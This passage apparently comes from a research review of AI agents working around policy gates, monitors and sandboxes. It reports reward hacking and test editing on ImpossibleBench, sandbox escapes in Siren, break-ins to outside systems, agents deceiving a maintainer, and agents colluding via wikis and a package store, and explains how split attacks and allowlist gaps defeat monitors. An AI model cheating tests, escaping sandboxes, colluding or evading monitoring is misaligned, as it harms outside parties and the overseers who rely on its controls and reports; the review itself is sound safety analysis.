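"Over the limit" means that the monitor could not keep its false alarms to 10% at any setting. The claim by Chen and colleagues holds up well on split tasks, with a catch rate of about 94% when false alarms are limited to 10%. Their point about cheap monitors also holds up well. Pramod and colleagues found that even a two-billion-parameter model kept an AUC of at least 0.90 when it read the whole conversation.

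Reading the earlier steps reduced the share of missed attacks from about 22% to between 4% and 7%. Even without memory, the monitor caught about 78% of attacks, which is surprising. This experiment's subtasks may have been less innocent than DecompBench's, or an agent's actions may reveal more about an attack than the requests behind them. Gemma 4 also knew the attacker's goal when it wrote the agent's replies, which could have made the attacks easier to detect. But detection hardly changed when the researchers rewrote 50 harmful conversations without telling it the goal.

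Monitors that judge requests did badly on planted instructions, because they flag conversations containing those instructions whether or not the agent obeys them. A monitor that judges the agent's action can tell the two cases apart. This is encouraging for policy layers, because a gate already judges actions.

The harm window runs from when the agent first commits to something harmful until the tool call that completes the attack. The best monitor raised its first flag within this window in only half of the split attacks. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each threshold using the test data. Choosing it beforehand lowered the scores by about 12 points on average. Almost all the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. An early block still prevents the harm, so the timing score understates how well such a monitor would protect an owner. However,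 blocking preparatory steps could also stop honest users, who take them too.

Pramod and colleagues also made copies of the harmful conversations in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most models, the monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. A gate built on such a monitor might shut down a session in which the agent had correctly refused.

A 10% false-alarm limit is also too loose for most owners. Suppose a company has 10,000 sessions a day, ten of which are attacks. A monitor that catches 95.6% of attacks would flag nine or ten of them and about 1,000 honest sessions, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. The company would need to review flags by hand, or set a stricter limit and miss more attacks.

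The attacks in this benchmark are also fixed in advance, and Pramod and colleagues warn that the results don't show how well monitors would work against someone trying to evade them. In *Helpful to a Fault*, an automated attacker planned a series of steps and adapted each request to the agent's last reply. This led agents to complete substantially more illicit tasks than single prompts did. An attacker who could adapt to a monitor's flags in the same way would probably lower the catch rates.

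### From refusals to gates

Most of these attacks had to get past the agent's own judgement or a text filter. The guard that Li and colleagues added comes closest to a policy layer with memory, because it sat outside the agent and checked each step against the whole run. Its result, a fall from 88% to 16%, suggests that a judge with a full record can stop many split attacks, though it is unknown how much legitimate work it would also stop.

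DecompBench's success rates are much weaker evidence about gates, because refusals depend heavily on how a request is worded. An agent asked to add a backdated entry to an audit log may refuse if the request sounds like forgery but comply if it sounds like maintenance. A gate that lets only the logging service write to the log would block the entry either way.

About three quarters of DecompBench's checks are fixed rules about the state of the office after the attack, so much of the harm shows up in records that a gate could read. But whoever wrote the checks knew which entry the attack would add, and an owner has to write rules without knowing that. There may be no rule that separates a falsified invoice from an honest correction, unless the gate can check for proof that somebody approved the change. A success rate of 68% could be far too high an estimate for an office with well-chosen rules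 and about right for one whose rules don't cover the records under attack.

The evidence from guard models applies better, at least to gates that use a judge. A per-action gate whose judge reads one request at a time would probably let through most of DecompBench's subtasks, as the three guard models did. A judge that reads tool calls might do better, since Pramod and colleagues' monitor caught most split attacks from the agent's current message alone. Nobody has tested both kinds of judge on the same attacks.

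None of these experiments shows whether an agent would split a task on its own initiative. A person or a separate model planned the split, and the agent received each piece as a new request. The agent had no rules to read, and no gate blocked it and made it look for another way. The experiments do show that ordinary models can plan a split. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, planned the splits for all of DecompBench. An agent that had a forbidden goal and knew the rules could probably plan one too.

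DecompBench also shows that a gate's record must carry over between sessions, because the attack passes from one session to the next through files and database entries. Keeping one record per user would help until the attacker opened a second account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their own monitor has this limit, but argue that extra accounts cost money and can look suspicious. They point to a 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by banning the accounts involved. A gate could also attach its record to the files and entries, so that the record would still apply when another account used them.

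Separate records also fail when an agent hands subtasks to other agents. Pramod and colleagues suggest monitoring the agent that assigns the subtasks, because its record contains all of them.

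## Experiments in which the agent looks for its own way round

In DecompBench and similar tests, someone else worked out the route and gave it to the agent in pieces. An agent doing an ordinary task may also find a forbidden route by itself, because it is quicker than the permitted one or nothing else works.

Long before language models could use tools, learning programs engaged in specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal or rule while defeating its purpose. Anthropic describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game with rewards at checkpoints along the course. The program never finished the race because it could get more reward by circling the same checkpoints.

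*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) kept a faulty goal fixed and varied how capable the program was. In one simulation, the program controlled a car joining a motorway and earned points for the average speed of all the traffic. Smaller versions merged normally, but larger ones stopped the car before it joined, which kept the motorway fast and left the car stranded. More capable programs often scored better on the faulty goal and worse on the real one, and sometimes the change was abrupt.

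The program controlling the car had no information about what its designers really wanted. A language model can read its instructions, so researchers can test whether an agent follows them when breaking them would improve its score.

### Programming tasks with no honest solution

Programmers check code with unit tests, small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected answer. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered such tests to contradict the written task. For example, the task might be to write a function that doubles a number, while a test requires an output of 5 for an input of 2. The instructions told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. An agent could therefore pass only by violating its instructions.

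The researchers made two altered versions of each of 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which consists of bugs in real open-source projects, and 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that requires a different answer to the same question.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. GPT-5's rate rose to 76% on the one-off version, perhaps because one wrong answer is easier to accommodate than a contradiction. On the one-off contest problems, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. The agents could only submit answers to the contest problems and had no tools, so they couldn't edit a test file. This may explain part of the gap, since most models cheated more when they had more tools.

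Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which the instructions explicitly forbade. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Some of their programs recognised a test and returned the expected answer, while others changed what counted as a match. These methods are examples of substitution and leave the tests untouched, so a gate that blocked edits to test files would not have stopped them.

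Zhong and colleagues also tried something close to such a gate, making the tests read-only and undoing any edits before scoring. This worked well against Opus 4.1, which relied on editing the tests, but other kinds of cheating continued. Some agents had used those other methods all along, so the remaining cheating doesn't show that agents switched methods after losing their first choice. Hiding the tests completely brought cheating close to zero, but agents then did worse on the original, honest tasks.

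*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects several later tests that found similar behaviour in newer models. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a programming benchmark called MirrorCode. The software company Cursor used another model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a version of SWE-bench. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Looking up a known fix is a problem for a benchmark but isn't always forbidden, so the 63% is weaker evidence of rule-breaking than the ImpossibleBench figures.

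### Clear instructions and a way to stop

Agents cheated much less on the contest problems when the instructions were clearer. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting versions with the loosest prompt and on 1% with the strictest, which told it to stop and report faulty tests. The same change lowered o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. Instructions made less difference on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

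On those larger tasks, OpenAI's models responded much better to being allowed to stop and ask for human help. Zhong and colleagues let agents do this by submitting a short message, which ended the run immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's changed much less. Without this option, an agent that stopped to explain the problem still received more messages about failed tests. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, but it also raised honest success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

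A policy layer could offer a similar way out by telling a blocked agent how to request approval. An instruction not to cheat may achieve little by itself. In a 2025 METR experiment that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of runs both with the original prompt and with one that asked it not to cheat. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer probably intended, and 70% when the wording was "Please do not reward hack" (cheat to earn a better score). Unlike the strictest ImpossibleBench prompt, these prompts didn't include instructions for what to do if the model couldn't finish honestly.

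A judge may also miss a workaround that comes with a plausible explanation. Models that reviewed complete ImpossibleBench transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case, Opus 4.1 described a change that contradicted its task as "backward compatibility", and the reviewing model accepted that description. Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, often one that treated the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

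### Agents that meet a block

Failing a test is different from being blocked by a gate, and there is less published evidence about what agents do after a block.

Rogero reports one case from the training of a coding model at Alibaba. The Qwen team blocked certain actions involving GitHub, and agents tried to get round the block with other commands. This is an attempt at substitution after a refusal, but Rogero does not say how often it happened.

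Rogero argues more generally that agents often escalate when someone closes one route to cheating. The examples range from searching for leaked answers, to looking for copies on other sites, to attacking outside systems. But they come from different models and tests, so they don't show one agent working through that sequence. A controlled test would give the same agent the same task several times and close one more route each time.

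Attempts to get round a restriction can be rare in training but still occur many times, because training involves so many episodes. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings about Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, or roughly one attempt in five. When it succeeded, it used the internet to download data that gave it a shortcut through its task.

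Anthropic came closer to testing a policy layer when it replayed records of incidents in which Claude models had entered outside systems during security exercises. It calculated which actions the judge in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked, then let the models continue from some of those points. The judge would have blocked 66% of the actions of Claude Mythos 5, a highly capable model that Anthropic provides to selected partners. After a block, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action to get around it, and the judge blocked that too. The changes Mythos 5 made to its actions were fairly simple, and Anthropic didn't test enough cases to estimate how often one would succeed.

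Claude Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking after a block and went back to gathering information. An unreleased research model also rarely continued its attack after a block, but this provided little protection because the judge would have blocked only 7% of its actions. Ray's two hypothetical agents, one that gives up after a block and one that tries again, therefore resemble real models. An owner who has tested a gate with Opus 4.7 can't assume that Mythos 5 will make the same number of further attempts.

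What an agent reads about its permission also affects what it does. When Anthropic replayed part of the Opus 4.7 record unchanged, the model engaged with an outside company's system in about 69% of replays, mostly just to read pages or data. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system that access wasn't permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and a firm prohibition in the user's message reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed it had permission until it read otherwise.

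### Sandboxes with a gap

A sandbox limits the files, programs and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tested what Claude models do when the sandbox has a weakness and a resource outside the sandbox would help with a routine task. Reaching that resource would bypass the sandbox.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that Siren has 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes. Each scenario adds a software job and places bait outside the sandbox, such as a useful file or login credential. The prompt may add pressure, such as a deadline, but never says that the agent may leave the sandbox. Combining these elements produced more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, which Anthropic gave to six models without the safeguards that accompany its released products.

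The newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Anthropic also counted how often a model used what it found in a way that no reasonable reading of its task allowed. This happened in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios for the newest models, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5, so most of the newest models' boundary crossings did not end in clear misuse. An owner may still care about the crossings, because an agent can come across confidential data while just looking around.

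Anthropic then changed the prompts and tools to find out what affected the rate:

| Change | Effect on how often models reached outside |
|---|---|
| Remove deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure | Changed by at most 6 percentage points |
| Remove text granting broad authority or asking for a thorough search | Fell by 23 to 26 points in five of six models |
| Add a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox | Fell by 7 to 33 points |
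| Describe the sandbox and list six rules about its boundary | Fell by 68% to 96% relative to the original rate |

Pressure had little effect, but asking the agents to search thoroughly had a large one. Some agents may have gone outside the boundary because they took that request literally, not because they were determined to finish no matter what. Stating the boundary would help in those cases. For the newest models, doing so reduced the rate of going outside it to about 2% or less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026).

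Reading the rules therefore made these agents more likely to follow them, even though the gap remained. This is encouraging for owners who publish their rules, but Siren's rules directly prohibited the result. An agent that reads a spending limit of 500 per order also learns that the rule doesn't mention two orders of 450. Siren doesn't test whether an agent would use such knowledge.

With the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode together, models reached outside the sandbox in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. Anthropic had used Siren to tune auto mode, so the combined result may be somewhat better than it would be in unfamiliar sandboxes. 杨 also reports Anthropic's caution that the figures do not estimate risk in real use, where deliberate weaknesses and bait are presumably less common. Owners still need to repair the sandbox, since even a small rate could matter across thousands of sessions.

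### Tasks that require crossing a boundary

Siren used tempting bait, but in other simulations the agent couldn't finish its task without doing something forbidden. Anthropic built these in September 2026 to reproduce behaviour from the security incidents. One was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Because of a mistake in the setup, the agent could get the flag only by leaving the stated scope of the exercise and acting on a simulated internet.

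Anthropic counted runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outside party's system, deceiving a person or planting malicious software. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Opus 5 in 31%. A second set of simulations covered software engineering, data and machine-learning work, and computer operations. In these, Anthropic counted attempts to cross the sandbox boundary when the task required it.

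| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempted sandbox escape in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The task had no permitted solution, and the model that ran the simulation actively tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the 82% figure does not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. In every run with a severely harmful action, the tested model also expressed a belief that at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people to be actors or bots.

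The environment was simulated, so some of these models may have behaved better with real people and systems. But Anthropic found that in the incidents, Mythos 5 was too ready to conclude that its environment was simulated when it was not. Anthropic's analyses of the model's internal activity also indicate that Mythos 5 is aware of crossing a line when it takes reckless actions for a user, so explaining the rules better might not be enough in such cases.

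A single test can't measure how willing an agent generally is to work around limits. Sonnet 4.6 attempted the most sandbox escapes but took severely harmful actions in only 27% of the security runs. Mythos 5.1 made no escape attempts in these simulations, yet it misused outside material in 12.7% of Siren's scenarios. Anthropic warns that the exact ranking of the models depends on details of the automated simulation.

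### Whether training teaches the habit

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, which can include cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) tested how far cheating would spread by training an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments where it was possible. Models had cheated in some of these environments during earlier training, and Anthropic had found weaknesses in the others during quality checks.

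The trained model became strongly focused on high scores. In simulated tasks it tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. It also tampered with the program that calculated its reward. Anthropic ran the security simulations on the model from before this training and on several publicly available models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

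This comparison is much stronger than one between two unrelated models because Anthropic changed the training and kept the starting model the same. In a simplified simulation of an attack on the AI repository Hugging Face, the version trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. However, another language model supplied the results of all tool calls, and Anthropic had deliberately filled the training with faulty tasks. The experiment shows that training can produce the habit, but ordinary training contains a smaller share of faulty tasks and may have a weaker effect.

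When Anthropic reviewed its production training environments in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included opportunities to cheat and tasks that didn't work. But it found no steady increase during training in how often models recognised a rule and then argued their way around it. In Mythos 5, this behaviour appeared in 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late. About one in eight of the Mythos 5 episodes flagged for it involved finding a loophole, such as arguing that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules.

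Training can also teach a model to accept a block. Anthropic built tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model only for admitting failure without trying to get past the obstacle. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because employees found the model more usable without them, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic continued training from a midpoint of the Mythos 5 run with a broader set of alignment tasks. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the new version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. The scale measures how a model justifies its actions and doesn't directly measure how often it would evade a gate.

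Other groups' results are mixed. Rogero describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 increasingly favoured the grading program over human instructions as training progressed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports many attempts to use reinforcement learning to teach small Qwen models to cheat, but the models learned very slowly, if at all, unless the prompts told them to look for ways to cheat. A small model may not find a working exploit often enough for the reward to strengthen the behaviour.

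Models may also pick up the habit from documents they are trained on, not only from rewards. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat without demonstrating it. Cheating became more or less common depending on the texts. They describe the work as preliminary, but it means that a developer can't rule out the habit just by checking which actions earned a reward.

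### Capability and splitting

These experiments are firm evidence that some agents look for workarounds without anyone asking them to. It is much less clear whether agents do so more as they become more capable. Pan and colleagues could isolate the effect of capability because they kept the faulty goal the same. Comparisons between released language models can't isolate it, because a newer model usually has different training as well as greater ability.

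Rogero finds that comparisons give conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same general pattern except among Claude models, where Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. The SpecBench benchmark found less cheating in more capable models, but METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

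Task difficulty complicates these comparisons. Thaman found that models which behaved honestly on standard tasks could start cheating on harder versions, but in ImpossibleBench, agents cheated more on the altered versions of easier tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a large project before it can find a shortcut. If so, more capable agents could cheat more on hard tasks, because they can find shortcuts more easily, and less on other tasks, because they are more likely to succeed honestly.

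Results from Anthropic's recent models show that training can outweigh any tendency for more capable models to use more workarounds. Clear misuse in Siren fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to at most 1.6% for Mythos 5.2. According to 杨, Anthropic hasn't fully established why, but thinks training models to respect boundaries may have helped.

An agent can also become less inclined to work around limits but better at it when it tries. In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model so far, but warned that its skill in software and security made it better at getting around restrictions. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that recent models, when told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, were more likely to evade a monitor that saw only their actions. An owner therefore needs to know both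 how often an agent tries to get around limits and how likely each attempt is to succeed.

None of these experiments measured whether agents choose splitting. The ImpossibleBench agents broke a rule directly or used substitution, and Siren measured bypass. The simulated attacks in Anthropic's security exercises often took many steps, but not all of those steps were permitted. Lian and colleagues' work on agents that meet a refusal also concerns substitution. Taneja and Weber's agent did split a failed installation command without being asked, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often agents do this.

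In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could ask an agent to buy the $900 desk under the $500 approval limit, with the top and legs also sold separately. They could count how often it places two orders instead of asking for approval, both when it can read the limit and when it can't. They would also need runs with no limit, since some agents might buy the desk in two parts anyway.

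## Red-team exercises and incidents in real systems

An experimenter can choose which rules an agent is given and count what it does next. Companies that use agents every day get evidence from red-team exercises, incidents and monitoring instead. A successful red-team attack shows that a failure is possible. An incident shows that a failure happened, but usually not how many other agents faced the same situation and behaved well. Monitoring can show roughly how often something happens if the company knows how much activity it watched.

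### An attack that came through the user

In February 2026, in an exercise against the company's staff, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code and asked for help running it. Most of the prompt was routine setup work, but one step told the agent to read a file of login credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

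That figure measures how reliably one prompt worked on one agent. It is a poor guide to how often such attacks succeed, because nobody counted the prompts an attacker might try and discard. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences check for actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the user had typed the instruction. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Only limits on the environment would have helped, such as a block on the outgoing connection or a sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach. The agent faced neither, so the exercise doesn't show how an agent gets around an effective rule.

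Taneja and Weber's disguised commands and Apollo Research's attacks on Claude Code's judge did target gates. But people prepared both in advance, so they don't show what an agent would do after reading the rules.

Since August 2026, Anthropic has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run a sandbox-escape exercise. The model first analyses the configuration of its sandbox and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. If it succeeds, it has to stop and report. Because the testers tell the model to try, the exercise tests whether an agent that knows the rules can get around them, but not whether it would do so without being told.

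### What an approved address allows

A gate in Anthropic's Claude Cowork checks the destination of each network connection against an allowlist of approved addresses. The list has to include Anthropic's own servers because the product can't work without them.

An outside party showed how an attacker could exploit a gate that approves uploads by destination. The attacker hides instructions in a file, along with the key to the attacker's own Anthropic account, and places the file in the user's folder. The agent follows the instructions, reads the user's other files and uploads them to that account. The gate allows the upload because the destination is on its approved list.

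The address was on the allowlist so that the agent could reach its model, but it also accepted file uploads to any account. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now regards each entry as permission to use every function that the agent can reach through that address. The same problem could affect a company that approves a document-sharing site so that its agent can read manuals. If the site also accepts uploads, the company has also allowed the agent to publish files there.

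Anthropic changed the gate so that it passes a request to Anthropic's servers only if the request carries the credential issued to that session, so the attacker's key no longer works. This check has to run inside the user's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. As with the daily payment limit, the gate could enforce the rule its owner wanted only once it took into account the details that rule depended on.

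Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders also reported three weaknesses in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a project's settings before it asked whether the user trusted the project. An attacker could put a hook in those settings, which would run at once. Owners normally use hooks to enforce rules, but an attacker could use this one to act before any rule applied. The agent had no part in this bypass. Anthropic now delays reading the settings until the user has accepted the project.

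### Monitoring across millions of runs

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures on how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. After each run, its most capable model at the time reviewed the record, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. OpenAI said this covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had by then operated for five months and covered tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate red-teaming. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

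If there were 20 million runs, 1,000 alerts would be one in 20,000, and the rate would be lower without the red-teaming. This rate leaves out milder cases of agents working around rules, which would not reach moderate severity. OpenAI found that its models could be too eager to work around restrictions to reach a user's goal, especially when the request unintentionally encouraged it. It saw no sign of goals beyond the task. These findings are useful evidence because the agents were doing ordinary work, with no bait and no deliberately impossible tasks.

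The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This suggests that it catches obvious misbehaviour, but is a weak test of whether it catches splitting. An employee is unlikely to notice a series of actions that each look normal, and a monitor might miss it for the same reason.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's online summary of its findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview circumvented a restriction in less than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and one session can contain hundreds. If each of 200 completions had an independent 0.01% chance of circumvention, about 2% of sessions would include one. The true share is probably lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit and an agent that circumvents one restriction may well circumvent several in the same session.

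Searching old records can also uncover cases, though it may miss some. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and found that Claude had broken into real companies' systems in six of them. The search had missed a set of runs that included a seventh break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same seven runs and nothing else as serious.

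Seven cases in 481 million transcripts is not a meaningful failure rate, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and the agents in them had no apparent opportunity to do the same thing. A useful rate would count only runs in which an agent met an obstacle and had a way around it. An agent's own account of events can also mislead an automated review. When Anthropic tried one of its newer monitors on the known incidents, the monitor missed the most serious one because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

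### Read-only access that allowed writing

In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues published evidence that OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages through public wikis. Willison (2026) describes their findings in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The agents were working on research tasks that required reading the web. A gate allowed requests of the kind that normally only read a page and blocked most of those that could change one.

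The gate relied on a convention that some old wiki software doesn't follow, so on those sites a permitted request could edit a page. The agents found such wikis and left answers there for one another. From their messages, they seem to have done so because the tasks had a time limit. They made the first test edits on 11 May, and in the week from 16 June they made about 13,000 edits on a dormant German wiki for software developers.

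This is substitution on a large scale. The gate checked the form of each request, and every edit had a permitted form, but OpenAI presumably cared about the effect. Willison thinks the agents clearly knew about the weakness and searched for sites that had it. It is less clear how so many of them settled on the same wiki. Willison suggests that training may have reinforced the choice, so that later agents started out knowing where to look, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed this when Willison wrote.

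The agents also adapted to a human moderator who was enforcing the wiki's rules by deleting their pages in alphabetical order. One agent, which had not been told about the order, worked it out from which pages had disappeared and made backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet.

Some agents found a second weakness in the gate that let them reach blocked destinations by disguising them as approved ones. TechSpot reports that one agent posted a method for getting past the sandbox, and another reported using it successfully 14 minutes later. A limit on refusals per session can slow an agent that is searching for gaps alone, but it does much less against a group that shares its results, because only one member has to find the gap.

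The full extent of the activity is unknown. A news report carried by Euronext quotes a software developer who found traces of it on at least ten sites, and Von Arx, whose group counted 23 previously unreported sites. TechSpot notes that nobody had independently confirmed the agents were OpenAI's, but the researchers had good reason to think they were, including visits from internet addresses OpenAI owns.

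The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later reported its own findings about OpenAI's agents. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, describes unpublished edits to Wikipedia pages and attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. The tool has a legitimate reason to contact outside sites, so this would also be substitution. Wikipedia allows automated edits only if someone discloses them and the community approves, which had not happened. The agents also tried and failed to use a public note-taking tool to reach other sites.

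### Other people's rules

The wiki moderator and Wikimedia cases illustrate a problem the earlier experiments mostly left out. An agent on the internet encounters policy layers that belong to other people, and its owner may not know they exist.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar cases involving Claude. Anthropic sorts them into four kinds:

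- Claude used an outside web service to get around limits in its own tool for fetching pages.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

The first is substitution, because the fetching tool still handled the requests and let them through. The second and third appear to bypass a website's access controls, but this classification is tentative because Anthropic withheld details to protect the sites. The form differs from these cases because the website accepted it and no technical rule seems to have blocked it.

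Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the cases much less severe than the break-ins it had found in July. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in response.

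### Security tests without a stated boundary

The seven runs that Anthropic found in its records came from four security tests, each a capture-the-flag exercise against a fictional company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, which was false because of a mistake in the setup. The prompts didn't specify which systems the models could attack.

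In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry used by programmers. The software was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real. In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

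These incidents were serious, but no rule failed, because nobody had set one. A statement that there is no internet access describes the environment. A model that finds a working connection may treat the description as wrong or, as several of these models did, treat the connection as part of the simulation. In either case, it has not been told to stay off the internet. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and to check that every task has a permitted solution.

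During a much larger attack, Mythos 5 encountered some of the registry's rules. It needed an account, which required an email address. The first email provider it looked at required a phone number, so it tried to find money to pay for one. When that failed, it searched for a substitute until it found a provider that the registry's rules didn't exclude.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security test with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that were outside the scope of the test and directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no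 harm resulting from any of the 19 actions.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages aren't reliable estimates for either model, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent and the runs were not independent. That agent left accounts and instructions in public for other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used them.

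AISI had deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download tools. This was its normal practice at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI hadn't told the agents not to use the internet for attacks or deceive people, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the task couldn't be solved within its scope. But agents also went out of scope in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

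### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents in the largest of these incidents knew they were breaking the rules. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the AI repository Hugging Face. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could redact their report, but they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

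OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of security tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some had been given an impossible task by mistake, and many of these began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed other agents' activity in a shared store of software packages and set up an unauthorised message board. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

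The agents were permitted to use the package store, so turning it into a message board began as substitution. Their actions became bypass when they broke out of their environment, used login credentials that one of them had found exposed online, and moved through Hugging Face's internal systems.

The agents also tried to get past a check that they believed existed. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answer to any task without solving it. They didn't simply submit these answers, because they had wrongly concluded from the benchmark's research paper that the scoring program would examine how they had obtained them. This mistake shaped most of what they did next. They looked for ways to change the targets, the scoring program and the records it might read, and hoped that data at Hugging Face would show them how the scoring worked.

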